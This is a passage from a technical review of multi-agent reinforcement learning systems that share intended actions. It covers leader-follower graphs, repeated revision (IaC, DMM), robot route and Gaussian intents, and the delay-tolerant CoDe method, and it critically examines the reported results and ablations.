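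The group's next system, DHCG, drops the restriction to trees. In *Deep Hierarchical Communication Graph in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wan and colleagues let each agent follow several others directly, as long as the links never form a loop. They argue that parallel exchange around a loop may never settle when a task has several equally good solutions, as happened at the crossroads. A training penalty discourages loops, and a further step projects the learned graph onto the nearest loop-free graph it can find.

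DHCG also shows that order alone does not guarantee a good joint action. One version learned Q-values for pairs of agents' actions and did best in predator-prey at penalties of both 2 and 5. Another passed intents along the same kind of graph but learned action probabilities directly, and failed even at a penalty of 2. Liu and colleagues explain that agents deciding one by one can settle on a solution that no single agent can improve, even though the team could do better.

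Early in training, a leader can get stuck because it learns to avoid announcing catches while the follower is still learning to join them. Each predator has five actions, so a follower that acts at random attempts a catch a fifth of the time. A joint catch earns 10. With a penalty of 5 for a lone attempt, a leader that announces a catch earns $10/5 - 4 \times 5/5 = -2$ on average, and one that does something else earns −1. At a penalty of 2, the same calculation slightly favours catching, so this cannot be the only reason for the failure. Attempting a catch is still risky because it is rewarded only if both predators take part, and people did better in games of this kind when both sides could speak.

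### Revising before anyone acts

The alternative is to let every agent revise its plan, but to train the revisions. *Learning Multi-Agent Intention-Aware Communication for Optimal Multi-Order Execution in Finance* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies this to stock trading. Each agent has to buy or sell a given number of shares in one company before the day ends. Purchases draw on a shared cash account, and sales add to it. If the buyers together ask for more than the account holds, the system cuts all their purchases, and some may miss the best price. A buyer therefore needs to know what the others are about to do in the same half hour. Fang and colleagues object that agents in Intention Sharing can respond to an intent only at the next step.

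Their system, IaC, runs $K$ rounds within each step. In round $k$ the agents exchange their hidden states and their latest intended actions, and then choose again:

$$(h_k^1, \dots, h_k^n) = C\big(h_{k-1}^1 \,\|\, a_{k-1}^1,\; \dots,\; h_{k-1}^n \,\|\, a_{k-1}^n\big), \qquad a_k^i \sim D(h_k^i),$$

where $C$ is the communication network and $D$ the decision network. The agents execute only the last round's actions, $a_K$.

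Training scores each round by how much it improved on the one before, $Q(s, \mathbf{a}_k) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}_{k-1})$, with the starting value set to 0. The scores add up to $Q(s, \mathbf{a}_K)$, the value of what the team finally does. The agents never observe what an abandoned intent would have earned, so a learned model estimates its value. At the crossroads, two cars that both switched from "wait" to "move" would crash and score −10. If only one switched, the score would be 1. Once one car moves and the other waits, no further change can score above 0. The cars can avoid switching together because each samples its intended action at random.

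The table shows averages over three test periods for each market. Gain is the improvement over the day's average price, in hundredths of a per cent, and "no cash" is the share of time the account was empty.

| Method | Gain, China | No cash, China | Gain, US | No cash, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each order trained alone (PPO) | 22.0 | 38.6% | 4.3 | 12.2% |
| CommNet | 23.9 | 4.1% | 6.1 | 1.4% |
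| TarMAC | 25.2 | 3.4% | 6.6 | 2.7% |
| Intention Sharing | 24.4 | 4.3% | 5.5 | 3.1% |
| IaC with CommNet's channel | 28.5 | 1.5% | 7.8 | 1.1% |
| IaC with TarMAC's channel | 28.9 | 1.4% | 8.1 | 1.1% |

IaC's lead comes from exchanging intended actions and scoring each round, since it uses the same communication channels as CommNet and TarMAC. The table does not show how much each contributes. Intention Sharing did no better than TarMAC overall. Its forecasts are a likely weak point because it has to predict a noisy market several steps ahead, whereas IaC does not predict the market at all.

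Fang and colleagues also executed the intents from earlier rounds to see whether revision helped. Profits rose from round to round, and conflicts over cash generally fell. With five rounds, successive intents differed less towards the end, so the agents were settling on plans instead of switching back and forth. More than three rounds brought little extra profit. Processing 1,000 orders took 50 milliseconds, well within the minute available for a decision.

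### Refining random intents in a maze

DMM, a system from September 2026, uses repeated revision for pathfinding, in which many agents must each reach their own goal on a grid without colliding. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) begins with a problem that remains even if every agent has learned its part perfectly. Two agents meet in a corridor one cell wide, with a single side cell where one can step aside. In some expert demonstrations one agent gives way, and in others the other does. Each agent therefore learns to go half the time and wait half the time at the critical moment, which is correct for each agent separately. But if they sample their actions independently, they collide or stall half the time. As in the example of the two goals, sharing more observations cannot fix this.

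DMM lets the agents settle on one of the solutions together. Each agent $u$ holds an intent $z_u$, a list with one number per action, and starts it at random. In each round it sends its neighbours a learned feature $h_u$ combined with this intent. From the messages it receives, it computes action probabilities and samples a vote $y_u$, which moves the intent a quarter of the way:

$$z_u \leftarrow 0.75\,z_u + 0.25\,e(y_u),$$

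where $e(y_u)$ gives the chosen action a high number and the others low ones. After four rounds the agent takes the action with the highest number in its intent.

The small step makes it harder for an agent to change its plan at the last moment. After four rounds, the votes have weights of 0.11, 0.14, 0.19 and 0.25, from first to last. An agent that votes "wait" three times and then "go" will normally still wait, because the first three votes have a combined weight of 0.43, against 0.25 for the last. The random start keeps a weight of 0.32, but its values are usually much smaller than a vote's, so it affects the result mainly by influencing the votes.

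In the corridor, DMM chose a valid pair of actions 94.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for three systems that sampled actions independently. The same trained DMM networks reached 83.7% with two rounds, 99.6% with eight and 99.9% with twelve. They kept using both solutions, so the improvement did not come from always making the same agent give way.

But the rounds achieve this only with the right training. DMM learns by imitating expert solutions, and training replaces each vote with the expert's action 80% of the time. When Vyaltsev and colleagues phased these corrections out completely, valid pairs fell to 50.1%, no better than independent sampling. Correcting only the votes gave 93.0%, and correcting only the starting intents gave 80.7%. This may be because agents learn to rely on a neighbour's intent only if it usually predicted the neighbour's action during training.

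On larger maps, the fairest comparison is with LC-MAPF, which has the same network structure and training data as DMM but samples each final action once. DMM generally solved more tasks, clearly more in some settings and barely more in others. Reinforcement learning then improved DMM further. With 192 agents in a warehouse, the improved DMM solved every task, while LC-MAPF solved 93.8%. With 256 agents on city maps, the improved DMM solved 92.2% and LC-MAPF 80.5%.

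### What the trained agents listen to

Vyaltsev and colleagues then altered the messages of trained agents in mazes, leaving each agent's own update and final choice as they were.

| What neighbours received | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Feature and current intent | Best overall |
| Current intent only | Small drop |
| Feature only | Sharp drop as the team grew |
| Feature and the first, random intent, repeated every round | About as bad as the feature only |
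| Complete messages, shuffled among agents | Sharp drop in large teams |

Repeating the first intent deliberately misleads neighbours, because each sender keeps revising its plan while they continue to receive the original. The agents' success fell about as much as if they had received no intent. Shuffling the messages shows that a recipient also needs those of the right neighbours. Reinforcement learning made the agents more robust to all these changes, but the general pattern remained.

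Vyaltsev and colleagues caution that they altered the messages only after training. The results show what these networks had learned to depend on, and a network trained without intents from the start might do much better. LC-MAPF is close to such a network, since its agents exchange learned features over several rounds but no intents. It solved most tasks in the warehouse and on the city maps, even with the largest teams. The sharp drop for "feature only" therefore probably exaggerates how much pathfinding agents need intents, and the gap between DMM and LC-MAPF is a better estimate.

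### Messages, time and guarantees

For a team of $n$ agents, the approaches compare as follows at each step.

| | One simultaneous exchange | Leader-follower forest | Repeated revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intents sent | $n$ | $n$ settled actions, after a first exchange to build the forest | $Kn$ |
| Waiting time | One exchange | Grows with the depth of the forest | $K$ exchanges |
| Does the announced action match the final one? | Not necessarily | Yes, for everything a follower hears from its leaders | Usually, after enough rounds |

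With 192 agents and four rounds, repeated revision takes 768 broadcasts, but the agents wait for only four exchanges. A single line would take 192 broadcasts and 191 exchanges. The forest's waiting time is between these two, but its algorithm needs the dependency weights of the whole team, so either every agent must have them all or a central computer must build the forest. The message count doesn't reflect this requirement. DMM's agents communicate with at most twelve neighbours, however large the team is.

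Only the ordered schemes guarantee that an agent will take the action it announced. That action can still be a poor one, as with the predators that learned to avoid catches. Repeated revision lets both agents adjust their plans, but their final choices can still conflict. In the corridor, 3.0% of DMM's choices after four rounds resulted in collisions. With the crossroads payoffs, that collision rate would lower the team's average reward by 0.3 per encounter, compared with the 1 earned for a successful crossing.

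Vyaltsev and colleagues acknowledge that DMM cannot rule out collisions. For their largest tests, they added a program that sees every agent's position and blocks unsafe moves. With it, DMM solved 1,598 of 1,600 standard tasks and guided more than a million agents through mazes, but the complete system was no longer decentralised.

IS-LFF, IaC and DMM fix actions only for the current step. At the next step, a leader can choose differently, and so can an agent that has gone through twelve rounds of revision. A longer plan, such as the imagined trajectory in Intention Sharing, can go out of date after its first action. Delay makes this worse because the plan may arrive after the sender has replaced it, which is the problem CoDe addresses.

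## Robots that share destinations, paths and maps

A robot can share where it is going as a pair of coordinates, a list of points along its route or a blurred region of a map. These forms go out of date at different rates, and some are much easier for the recipient's network to use.

### Drawing a teammate's route on the recipient's map

In *Spatial Intention Maps for Multi-Agent Mobile Manipulation*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained teams of four robots to collect scattered objects. Each robot builds an overhead map from its own camera and crops it to the area around itself, rotated so that the robot is at the centre, facing up. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, computes a Q-value for driving to the spot shown by each pixel of this crop. The robot then drives to the spot with the highest value.

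The robots choose actions at different times, so when one chooses, the others are already driving and have each broadcast their route as a list of $(x, y)$ waypoints. The robot that is choosing draws these routes as an extra layer of its own map. Each route has the value 1 at the teammate's current position and fades linearly along its length, so the teammate will reach fainter pixels later. This puts the intents on the same grid as the walls, the objects and the robot's possible actions. Because each intent is an action already in progress, the robots avoid the problem of the two cars that kept revising their plans in reply to each other.

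In the main task, the robots bring 10 or 20 objects to a corner. Some rooms have doorways or tunnels only one robot wide. A robot earns 1 for each object it delivers and loses 1 for hitting a teammate, so the rewards are individual rather than shared as in a Dec-POMDP. The table shows how many objects four lifting robots collected before a time limit, averaged over five training runs.

| Environment | Objects | Routes drawn on the map | Destinations as plain coordinates | No intents |
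|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, empty | 10 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Small, with divider | 10 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Large, empty | 20 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.6 |
| Large, with doors | 20 | 19.6 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Large, with tunnels | 20 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| Large, with rooms | 20 | 19.5 | 17.6 | 16.6 |

The time limit was the time the most efficient policy took to finish, so the best method scores close to the maximum by design. Robots without intents often approached the corner together, saw each other coming and all backed away. Intents made the most difference for a team of two lifting and two throwing robots in the room with doors, which collected 19.5 objects with intents and 6.2 without. They made little difference in a search task where robots only had to touch each object (19.5 with intents and 18.5 without).

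### Which parts of the drawing mattered

Wu and colleagues also gave the network each teammate's destination as plain coordinates, in two constant layers, one for $x$ and one for $y$. This helped very little in settings with doors or tunnels. A straight line drawn from each teammate to its destination, even through walls, generally worked about as well as the true route, and so did a route that did not fade. The drawn route's advantage over coordinates therefore depended little on the exact path or the timing, and a message of two numbers would have been enough if the recipient drew the line itself. Circles marking the destinations were less useful than lines, though better than nothing. Wu and colleagues conclude that the drawing needs a clear visual link between each robot and its destination.

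They also trained a second network to predict the intention map from the recipient's own map and its teammates' recent tracks. Robots using these predictions did almost as well as robots that exchanged messages. This supports the argument that intents can be redundant, since the recipient could work out most of what the message contained. But the recipient had to track its teammates, and the second network needed their true intents as training targets. Senders can make such inferences easier. In *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), three real robots had to meet, without exchanging messages, at one of two equally distant points. They took exaggerated paths to show which point they had chosen.

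Wu and colleagues ran the trained policies on four real lifting robots without further training. The robots collected all 10 objects in 1 minute 56 seconds on average over five runs. Markers gave the positions of robots and objects, and a simulation mirroring the room supplied the robots' views. Wu and colleagues did not test the real robots without intents, so the evidence for the gain from sharing intents comes only from simulation.

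### A Gaussian over possible futures

Wu's robots choose a destination and drive there. In *Intent-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Informative Path Planning* (Yang, Cao and Sartoretti, 2023), robots measure a quantity such as gas concentration across a square area, and each can travel only a limited distance. They share their measurements, and their plans are less settled because every new reading can change which places are worth visiting next.

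Before each move, a robot therefore samples eight possible paths from its own policy and summarises them as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over positions. A destination intent uses only the end points of the paths, while a trajectory intent uses all their waypoints. For points $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the mean and covariance are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} p_k, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}(p_k - \mu)(p_k - \mu)^{\top}.$$

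The robot broadcasts $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which take five numbers on a flat map. Each recipient adds up its teammates' Gaussians, normalises the sum and evaluates the result at every place on its own roadmap.

Suppose a robot at $(0, 0)$ samples three paths of two waypoints each: $(2, 1)$ then $(3, 3)$, $(2, 0)$ then $(6, 0)$, and $(2, -1)$ then $(3, -3)$. The covariance between $x$ and $y$ is zero for both kinds of intent.

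| Intent | Points used | Mean | Variance in $x$ | Variance in $y$ | Density at (2, 0) | Density at (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 3 | (4, 0) | 2 | 6 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Trajectory | 6 | (3, 0) | 2 | 3.3 | 0.048 | 0.007 |

The trajectory intent puts more weight on the ground the robot is about to cross, while the destination intent spreads its weight further out. Both are Gaussians that lose the order of the waypoints and have a single peak, which can be in the wrong place. If there were no middle path, the robot would go either up or down, but both Gaussians would peak between the two routes, where it doesn't plan to go.

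Gonzales, Oh and Moore (2025), in *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination*, avoid this by having robots share several candidate paths separately. One real model car and two virtual ones had to cross a circle to the opposite side. The cars avoided collisions in eight of ten runs when each shared two candidate paths, and in one of ten when each shared one. A central program chose the final combination of paths, so the gain doesn't come from the messages alone.

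Yang and colleagues scored each team by the uncertainty left in the areas of interest, so lower is better. With three robots, each able to travel three times the side length of the square, the learned planner scored 13.4 without intents. Its scores with intents depended on the length of the sampled paths.

| Waypoints per sampled path | Destination intent | Trajectory intent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.6 | 9.7 |
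| 6 | 12.5 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 12.6 | 8.9 |

Trajectory intents did better than destination intents at every path length. Destination intents worked best with short paths, whose end points change least from one plan to the next. Trajectory intents worked best with paths of medium length, although results for six and nine waypoints differed by no more than the variation between trials. Trajectory intents may do better simply because they always include the next few waypoints, which the robot is most likely to reach. Yang and colleagues believe instead that attention lets a recipient pick out the reliable parts of an imperfect intent, but the recipient can't tell near waypoints from distant ones once the sender has merged them all into one Gaussian.

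### Do longer shared paths do harm?

Yang and colleagues also tested a conventional planner in which robots plan one after another. Each robot grows a tree of random paths and picks the best one given the paths its teammates have announced. It then drives a distance of 0.2, where the side of the square is 1, and plans again. The team scored 16.9 with paths 0.3 to 0.4 long, 56.0 with paths 0.6 to 0.7 long, and 151.6 with paths 0.9 to 1.0 long.

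A robot in the last group follows only about a fifth of its announced path before replanning, so its teammates may avoid places it never visits. Yang and colleagues conclude that sharing long paths hurts the team because robots often don't follow them.

This is plausible, but the experiment lengthened both the message and the planner's search, and good long paths are harder to find at random. Another result suggests that the search was a large part of the problem. Robots with short paths that could communicate only within a distance of 0.3 missed many of each other's plans and measurements, yet they scored 52.3, about a third of 151.6. False intents can be worse than none, but probably not by that much. A cleaner test would let robots search far ahead and announce only the first part of the path.

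Lew, Cao and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, later tried to improve the forecasts. In *AID*, they argue that sampling a path step by step is slow and lets errors build up, so their system generates the whole path at once with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it repeatedly. For ten robots, total planning time fell from 312 seconds to 67, but the robots gathered about as much information as before. The robots still replan after the first two of the eight positions in each path, so a more coherent forecast can go out of date just as quickly.

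*Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration with Probabilistic Peer Intent and Multi-hop Plan Propagation* (Jamwal, Chebrolu and Kalyanakrishnan, 2026) also suggests that sharing whole paths is not always harmful. Its robots map unknown areas and replay each other's planned paths in simulation to predict what their teammates will have mapped. Five robots took 108 seconds to map 95% of a tunnel system without coordination, 100 seconds when they could exchange paths only at close range, and 80 seconds when every robot always had all the others' paths. Constant access was also the fastest of the three in open, forest and urban maps. These robots replan as well, but their teammates receive the new path, so an abandoned plan does less damage.

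### Detail and durability

A detailed intent lets robots coordinate more closely, but more of it can become false. For example, if a robot heading to the kitchen steers around a chair, its announced waypoints become wrong, even though it is still going to the kitchen.

A coarse intent stays accurate only if the sender has committed to it. The destinations in Wu's experiments stay accurate because each robot drives to its chosen spot before choosing again. In the information-gathering task, an end point is only the last step of a forecast, and it is the first part to go wrong. This may explain why sharing only a destination was nearly enough in Wu's experiments but worse than sharing the whole path in the information-gathering task.

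Blurring a path is another way to make it less exact. Jamwal and colleagues surround each announced path with a field that falls off with distance, and discard plans more than five seconds old. At a distance $d$ in metres from a point $k$ steps along the path, the field's strength is

$$e^{-0.02k}\,e^{-d^2/2}.$$

Ten steps ahead, the field's strength is 0.82 on the path, 0.50 one metre away and 0.11 two metres away. The planner penalises routes through strong parts of the field. With five robots, this cut the time to map 95% of a forest from 117 to 95 seconds, but increased the time for the urban map from 169 to 180 seconds. Mapping was slower with blurred intents than with exact paths in six of ten combinations of map and team size, though many of the differences were within the variation between runs.

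Jamwal and colleagues explain that robots can be close together for different reasons. Two nearby robots in a forest may be mapping the same trees, while two in a tunnel may only need the same corridor to reach different places. Blurring removes detail without adding the information needed to tell these cases apart, and the researchers call for intents that describe goals. They also ran the system on three real robots, but without a comparison that would show what the intents contributed.

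Other recent robots do announce goals or named actions. In *MRBTP* (2025), a robot broadcasts the name of an action, such as opening a door, when it starts, and broadcasts again when it stops, to withdraw the intent. A teammate that hears the first broadcast doesn't open the door too, but it waits until the door is actually open before carrying a package through, in case the first robot fails.

In *DM³-Nav* (Kashiri, Jamsandekar and Yazıcıoğlu, 2026), robots announce which object they are looking for. If two robots choose the same one, the robot with the lower score for it yields. In simulation, communication raised the share of successful searches from 68.6% to 74.6%. But the robots also exchanged maps, and each of these searches had only one target, so dividing up targets can hardly explain the gain. Two real robots later found eight objects in an office in 14 minutes, but that test had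 no comparison.

### Fixed formats and learned ones

Coordinates and object names have a meaning that the designer sets before training. A learned vector gets its meaning from the networks that send and receive it. Suppose a recipient's first layer multiplies the message $m$ by a matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $R$, a second team could send $Rm$ and use the layer $WR^{-1}$, since

$$(WR^{-1})(Rm) = Wm.$$

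The two teams behave identically and earn the same reward, so training does not favor either code. If $R$ swaps two components, one team might send $(1, 0)$ for the north door and $(0, 1)$ for the south door, while the other does the opposite. A robot moved between the teams would misread every message. *Embodied Semantic Communication for Collective Autonomous Agents* (2026) likewise describes learned intent sharing as dependent on shared experience and feedback between the agents.

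Zhao and colleagues' robots combine the two kinds of format. Each robot sends its planned actions and predicted internal states for three steps. The actions are control commands, which mean the same thing to any robot of the same build. The internal states come from the sender's own encoder, and the robots share no network parameters, so each recipient has to learn its teammates' codes during training. Within such a team, learned forecasts can still be robust to lost messages, because the recipient uses a forecast it stored earlier. The system worked on two real four-legged robots that pushed a box together.

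Robots can use each other's coordinates only if they measure them from the same origin and in the same directions. Jamwal and colleagues assume they do. Kashiri and colleagues' robots each start with their own coordinates and work out the conversion by matching features in their two maps. If the match is poor, they reject it and carry on separately. In *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), robots in a car park describe their intents in ordinary language, such as "going left", instead of coordinates. People can read these messages too, but the recipient has to know which robot's left is meant.

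The designer also has to encode the right information, and the recipient's network has to be able to use it. Wu's plain coordinates had a fixed meaning but hardly helped in rooms with doors. A drawn route shows only where the sender is going. The recipient learned how to respond while training with particular teammates, so it might respond badly to an unfamiliar partner that sends its route in the same format.

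## CoDe: intents for delayed channels, compared with NDQ and TarMAC

In most of the learned systems so far, a message arrives within the same step or one step later. *CoDe* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies slower channels, on which the sender may act several times before anyone receives its message. If the delay is fixed, all the messages an agent receives at a given step are equally old, but if it varies, sampled from a normal distribution, a message from five steps ago can arrive with or after one from the last step. Agents keep the newest message from each teammate and reuse it until a newer one arrives.

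Late messages can do harm. When Song and colleagues delayed the messages of existing systems in StarCraft battles, some teams did worse than with no communication. In *CAIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same in ablations of a newer system that also sends intents. Waiting for messages can also do harm. In *VIL2C*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had predators repeat their last action while waiting. Two systems that always waited for 30% of the available time received less reward than predators that never communicated.

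CoDe sends an agent's intent, which should stay useful for longer than its position. The position changes at every step, but the agent may keep heading for the same place.

### How CoDe infers an intent

A recurrent network summarizes agent $i$'s observation history as $h_i^t$. An encoder maps this summary and the agent's previous action to the means and variances of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws its intent $e_i^t$. All agents share these networks, and CoDe trains them together with QMIX. Besides the usual error in the team's Q-value, three loss terms shape the intent.

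The inference loss trains the intent to help predict the sender's next $K$ actions, starting with the current one. A recurrent decoder $G$ starts from the history summary. At each step a network $F$ reads the decoder's state $g$ and the original intent, and assigns a probability $\hat p$ to each action:

$$g^{t+k} = G\big(g^{t+k-1}, o_i^{t+k}, \hat a_i^{t+k-1}\big), \qquad \hat p^{\,t+k} = F\big(e_i^t, g^{t+k}\big), \qquad g^{t-1} = h_i^t,$$

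$$\mathcal{L}_{inf} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\log \hat p^{\,t+k}\big(a_i^{t+k}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat a$ is the decoder's previous guess, except at the first step, where it is the real previous action. If $K = 3$ and the network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the actions actually taken, the loss is $0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02$.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that a recipient could read the plan from the intent. The decoder receives the sender's later observations $o_i^{t+k}$, which the training program can look up in recorded episodes but no recipient has. It also receives the history summary and the previous action, which are the only inputs the sender uses to compute the intent. A flexible enough decoder could therefore predict just as well from a blank intent. $F$ uses the intent at every step, so training probably puts some of the plan there, but the loss doesn't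 measure how much.

Song and colleagues decoded the intents in a hallway episode and found that the predicted moves matched what the agents were doing. If the decoder again received the history and the later observations, the match is only weak evidence of what the intent alone encodes.

The continuity loss keeps successive intents similar. With $\theta_t$ as the angle between the intents at steps $t-1$ and $t$, it is

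$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\theta_t\big].$$

Two intents that point the same way score −1, and two at right angles score 0. An intent that never changed would get the best possible score but convey nothing, so this loss conflicts with the inference loss. It also compares only neighbouring steps, so small turns can add up. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. If the intent keeps turning in the same direction at that rate, it has turned 55 degrees after three steps and 91 degrees after five, when its cosine with the original intent is about 0. With a cosine of 0.99 per step, it turns 41 degrees in five steps.

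The third term keeps the intent's distribution close to a standard normal one. Song and colleagues added it because the continuity loss tends to narrow the distribution. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign, which would push the distribution away from the normal and is presumably a slip.)

### Combining messages of different ages

Each message contains the sender's identity, its intent $e$, its history summary $h$ and the time of sending. Because of the summary, CoDe sends an observation message with every intent. Including the intent mainly saves computation, since a recipient with the same networks could derive nearly the same intent from the summary and the sender's previous action.

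The recipient weights its teammates by matching its own current intent against theirs. It then discounts each weight for the age $\Delta t_j$ of the message:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(e_i W^Q)\cdot(e_j W^K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \hat\alpha_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\gamma_T^{\Delta t_j}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j\ne i}\hat\alpha_{ij}\,[e_j \,\|\, h_j]\,W^V.$$

The matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ are learned, $d_k$ is the length of the keys, and $\gamma_T$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The recipient computes its Q-values from the sum $c_i$, its own intent and its history summary. As in MAIC, training penalises the entropy of the weights so that each agent concentrates on a few teammates.

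With a discount of 0.9, a message three steps old keeps $0.9^3 = 0.73$ of its weight, and one five steps old keeps $0.9^5 = 0.59$. Suppose the intents alone would give two senders weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

| | No delay | Both 3 steps old | Both 5 steps old | Sender 1: 3 steps, sender 2: 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Sender 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
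| Total | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

CoDe doesn't rescale the weights to add up to 1. When all messages are equally old, sender 1 keeps 1.5 times the weight of sender 2, and the discount only makes the recipient rely less on both. The discount favours newer messages only when the ages differ, as in the last column, where sender 1 has 1.85 times the weight of sender 2.

CoDe trains without delay, so the discount is always 1 during training, and the Q-value network is never trained on the smaller sums it receives on a slow channel. The time stamp also affects only the message's weight. If an agent announces "left, left, enter", the recipient's network can distinguish a plan that begins now from one that began three steps ago only by how much the message has shrunk.

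An older intent also covers fewer future steps. With $K = 5$, an intent sent at step $t$ covers the actions from $t$ to $t+4$. A recipient acting on it three steps later can still use two of the five predictions, and after five steps all of them are in the past. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction length limits CoDe and that it struggles with longer delays.

### Results without delay

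Song and colleagues compared CoDe with seven earlier systems, including QMIX, TarMAC, NDQ, MAIC and T2MAC. In T2MAC, which dates from 2024, agents write personalised messages and choose when and with whom to communicate. The StarCraft tests used eight battles: two rated super hard, three from the NDQ experiments and three new ones. The new battles place units at random, so agents have to find both their allies and their enemies. CoDe learned quickly and did well in nearly all eight battles, while most of the other systems achieved little in the new ones.

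CoDe also scored more often than the other methods in two tasks from Google Research Football, a simulated football game, and did best in hallways with four and five agents. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

In Song and colleagues' ablation without delay, removing the inference loss, the continuity loss or both made no significant difference. They reasonably explain that a message that arrives immediately needs no long-term intent. But then the two losses cannot be the source of CoDe's delay-free lead, so the ablation doesn't support their claim that intents explain the football and hallway results.

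They also report that without both losses the intents become close to random. If so, a team whose intents conveyed almost no information did about as well as full CoDe, and most of that performance must have come from the history summary. This is easy to believe in the hallway task, because agents that shared full observations had already solved versions of it in which NDQ and TarMAC did badly.

All the other systems ran fully connected in the delay-free tests, so every agent sent messages to every other. This probably didn't hurt NDQ, because it trains with all its messages and cuts them only afterwards. A system that learns when not to send may perform worse, as the traffic signals of Bokade and colleagues did in Pasubio when they had to send everything. The delay-free tests compare what the systems send and how they combine it, but don't measure how well they save messages.

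### Results with delay

The table gives percentage win rates in six StarCraft battles with fixed delays. Each cell shows the result for a delay of three steps, then five. The last three battles are the new ones.

| Battle | NDQ | TarMAC | MAIC | T2MAC | CoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1o_2r_vs_4r | 63.1, 48.2 | 33.3, 24.7 | 48.0, 44.6 | 56.3, 55.1 | 60.8, 52.3 |
| 1o_10b_vs_1r | 52.0, 46.7 | 47.2, 39.5 | 26.2, 25.1 | 55.3, 43.5 | 59.3, 49.8 |
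| 5z_vs_1ul | 39.2, 37.8 | 48.4, 42.7 | 66.8, 61.3 | 43.8, 39.3 | 67.7, 68.6 |
| 5m_large | 39.6, 25.4 | 28.2, 12.0 | 8.4, 6.2 | 13.1, 3.5 | 33.7, 29.7 |
| 1c4z_vs_1ul | 6.3, 5.5 | 61.1, 56.4 | 14.4, 11.1 | 15.3, 13.7 | 72.0, 64.0 |
| 2s3z_vs_1ul | 8.2, 7.7 | 43.1, 32.8 | 6.0, 4.6 | 15.1, 17.1 | 89.3, 87.3 |

CoDe came first in 20 of 24 comparisons. At a delay of three steps, NDQ beat it in 1o_2r_vs_4r (63.1 to 60.8) and in 5m_large (39.6 to 33.7). The first difference is well within the variation between runs, but the second is not. At five steps, T2MAC was slightly ahead of CoDe in 1o_2r_vs_4r. With varying delays that averaged three steps, CoDe led in all six battles. When the average was five, NDQ won 36.7% of the 5m_large games and CoDe won 28.3%.

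CoDe's margin over the best rival depends heavily on the battle. In the three battles from the NDQ experiments, at a delay of three, CoDe ranged from 2.3 points behind to 4.0 points ahead. In 2s3z_vs_1ul, it was 46 points ahead. Song and colleagues designed that battle themselves to require the kind of exploration they expected CoDe to do well at.

The most striking comparison, CoDe's 89.3% win rate against NDQ's 8.2% in 2s3z_vs_1ul, is a poor measure of delay tolerance. NDQ's win rate stayed between 7.6% and 8.2% under all four delay settings, so it had probably failed to learn the task in the first place. TarMAC's win rate is more informative because it fell from 43.1% to 32.8% with fixed delays and to about 21% with varying ones.

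The drop in win rate as the delay grows from three steps to five is a rough measure of robustness. Averaged over the six battles, CoDe's win rate fell from 63.8% to 58.6%, a loss of about 8% of its wins. MAIC lost 10%, T2MAC 13%, NDQ 18% and TarMAC 20%. CoDe was the most robust by this measure, but it already had most of its lead at a delay of three steps. Without delay-free win rates, we can't tell how much of the lead comes from tolerating delay and how much from being better at these battles to begin with.

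### What the alignment contributes

Song and colleagues call the matching of intents "intent alignment" and the discount for a message's age "timeliness alignment". They tested CoDe with each removed in turn. The full system's scores in that test match its scores for varying delays with an average of three steps.

| Version | 1o_10b_vs_1r | 1c4z_vs_1ul | 2s3z_vs_1ul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoDe | 62.1 | 71.0 | 88.0 |
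| No age discount | 58.5 | 65.8 | 83.7 |
| No intent alignment | 35.6 | 60.4 | 79.6 |
| Neither | 33.8 | 59.5 | 78.3 |

Removing the age discount lowered performance by 4 to 5 points, and removing intent alignment lowered it by 8 to 27. But removing intent alignment also removes the attention step. A closer test would keep the attention and compute the match from the history summaries, as TarMAC does with its hidden states. Without that control, the ablation shows that weighting teammates unequally helps, but the benefit may not come from their intents.

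In 2s3z_vs_1ul, CoDe without either kind of alignment still won 78.3% of its games, while TarMAC won 20.9% under the same delays. Alignment therefore accounts for less than 10 of the 67 points between full CoDe and TarMAC. In the Overseer battle, however, CoDe without alignment would have been well behind NDQ, which won 59.2%.

Separate tests of the two intent losses give the best evidence that the intents matter. Removing either loss or both clearly lowered performance under delay but made no difference without it. This is consistent with predictive, stable intents compensating for lateness. The losses may also help indirectly by making the history summary more stable, since gradients from the inference loss flow into the network that computes the summary.

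### How sparse schemes tolerate delay

NDQ and TarMAC also showed some robustness, which Song and colleagues attribute to sparse communication. When agents base a decision on only a few messages, few stale ones can affect it.

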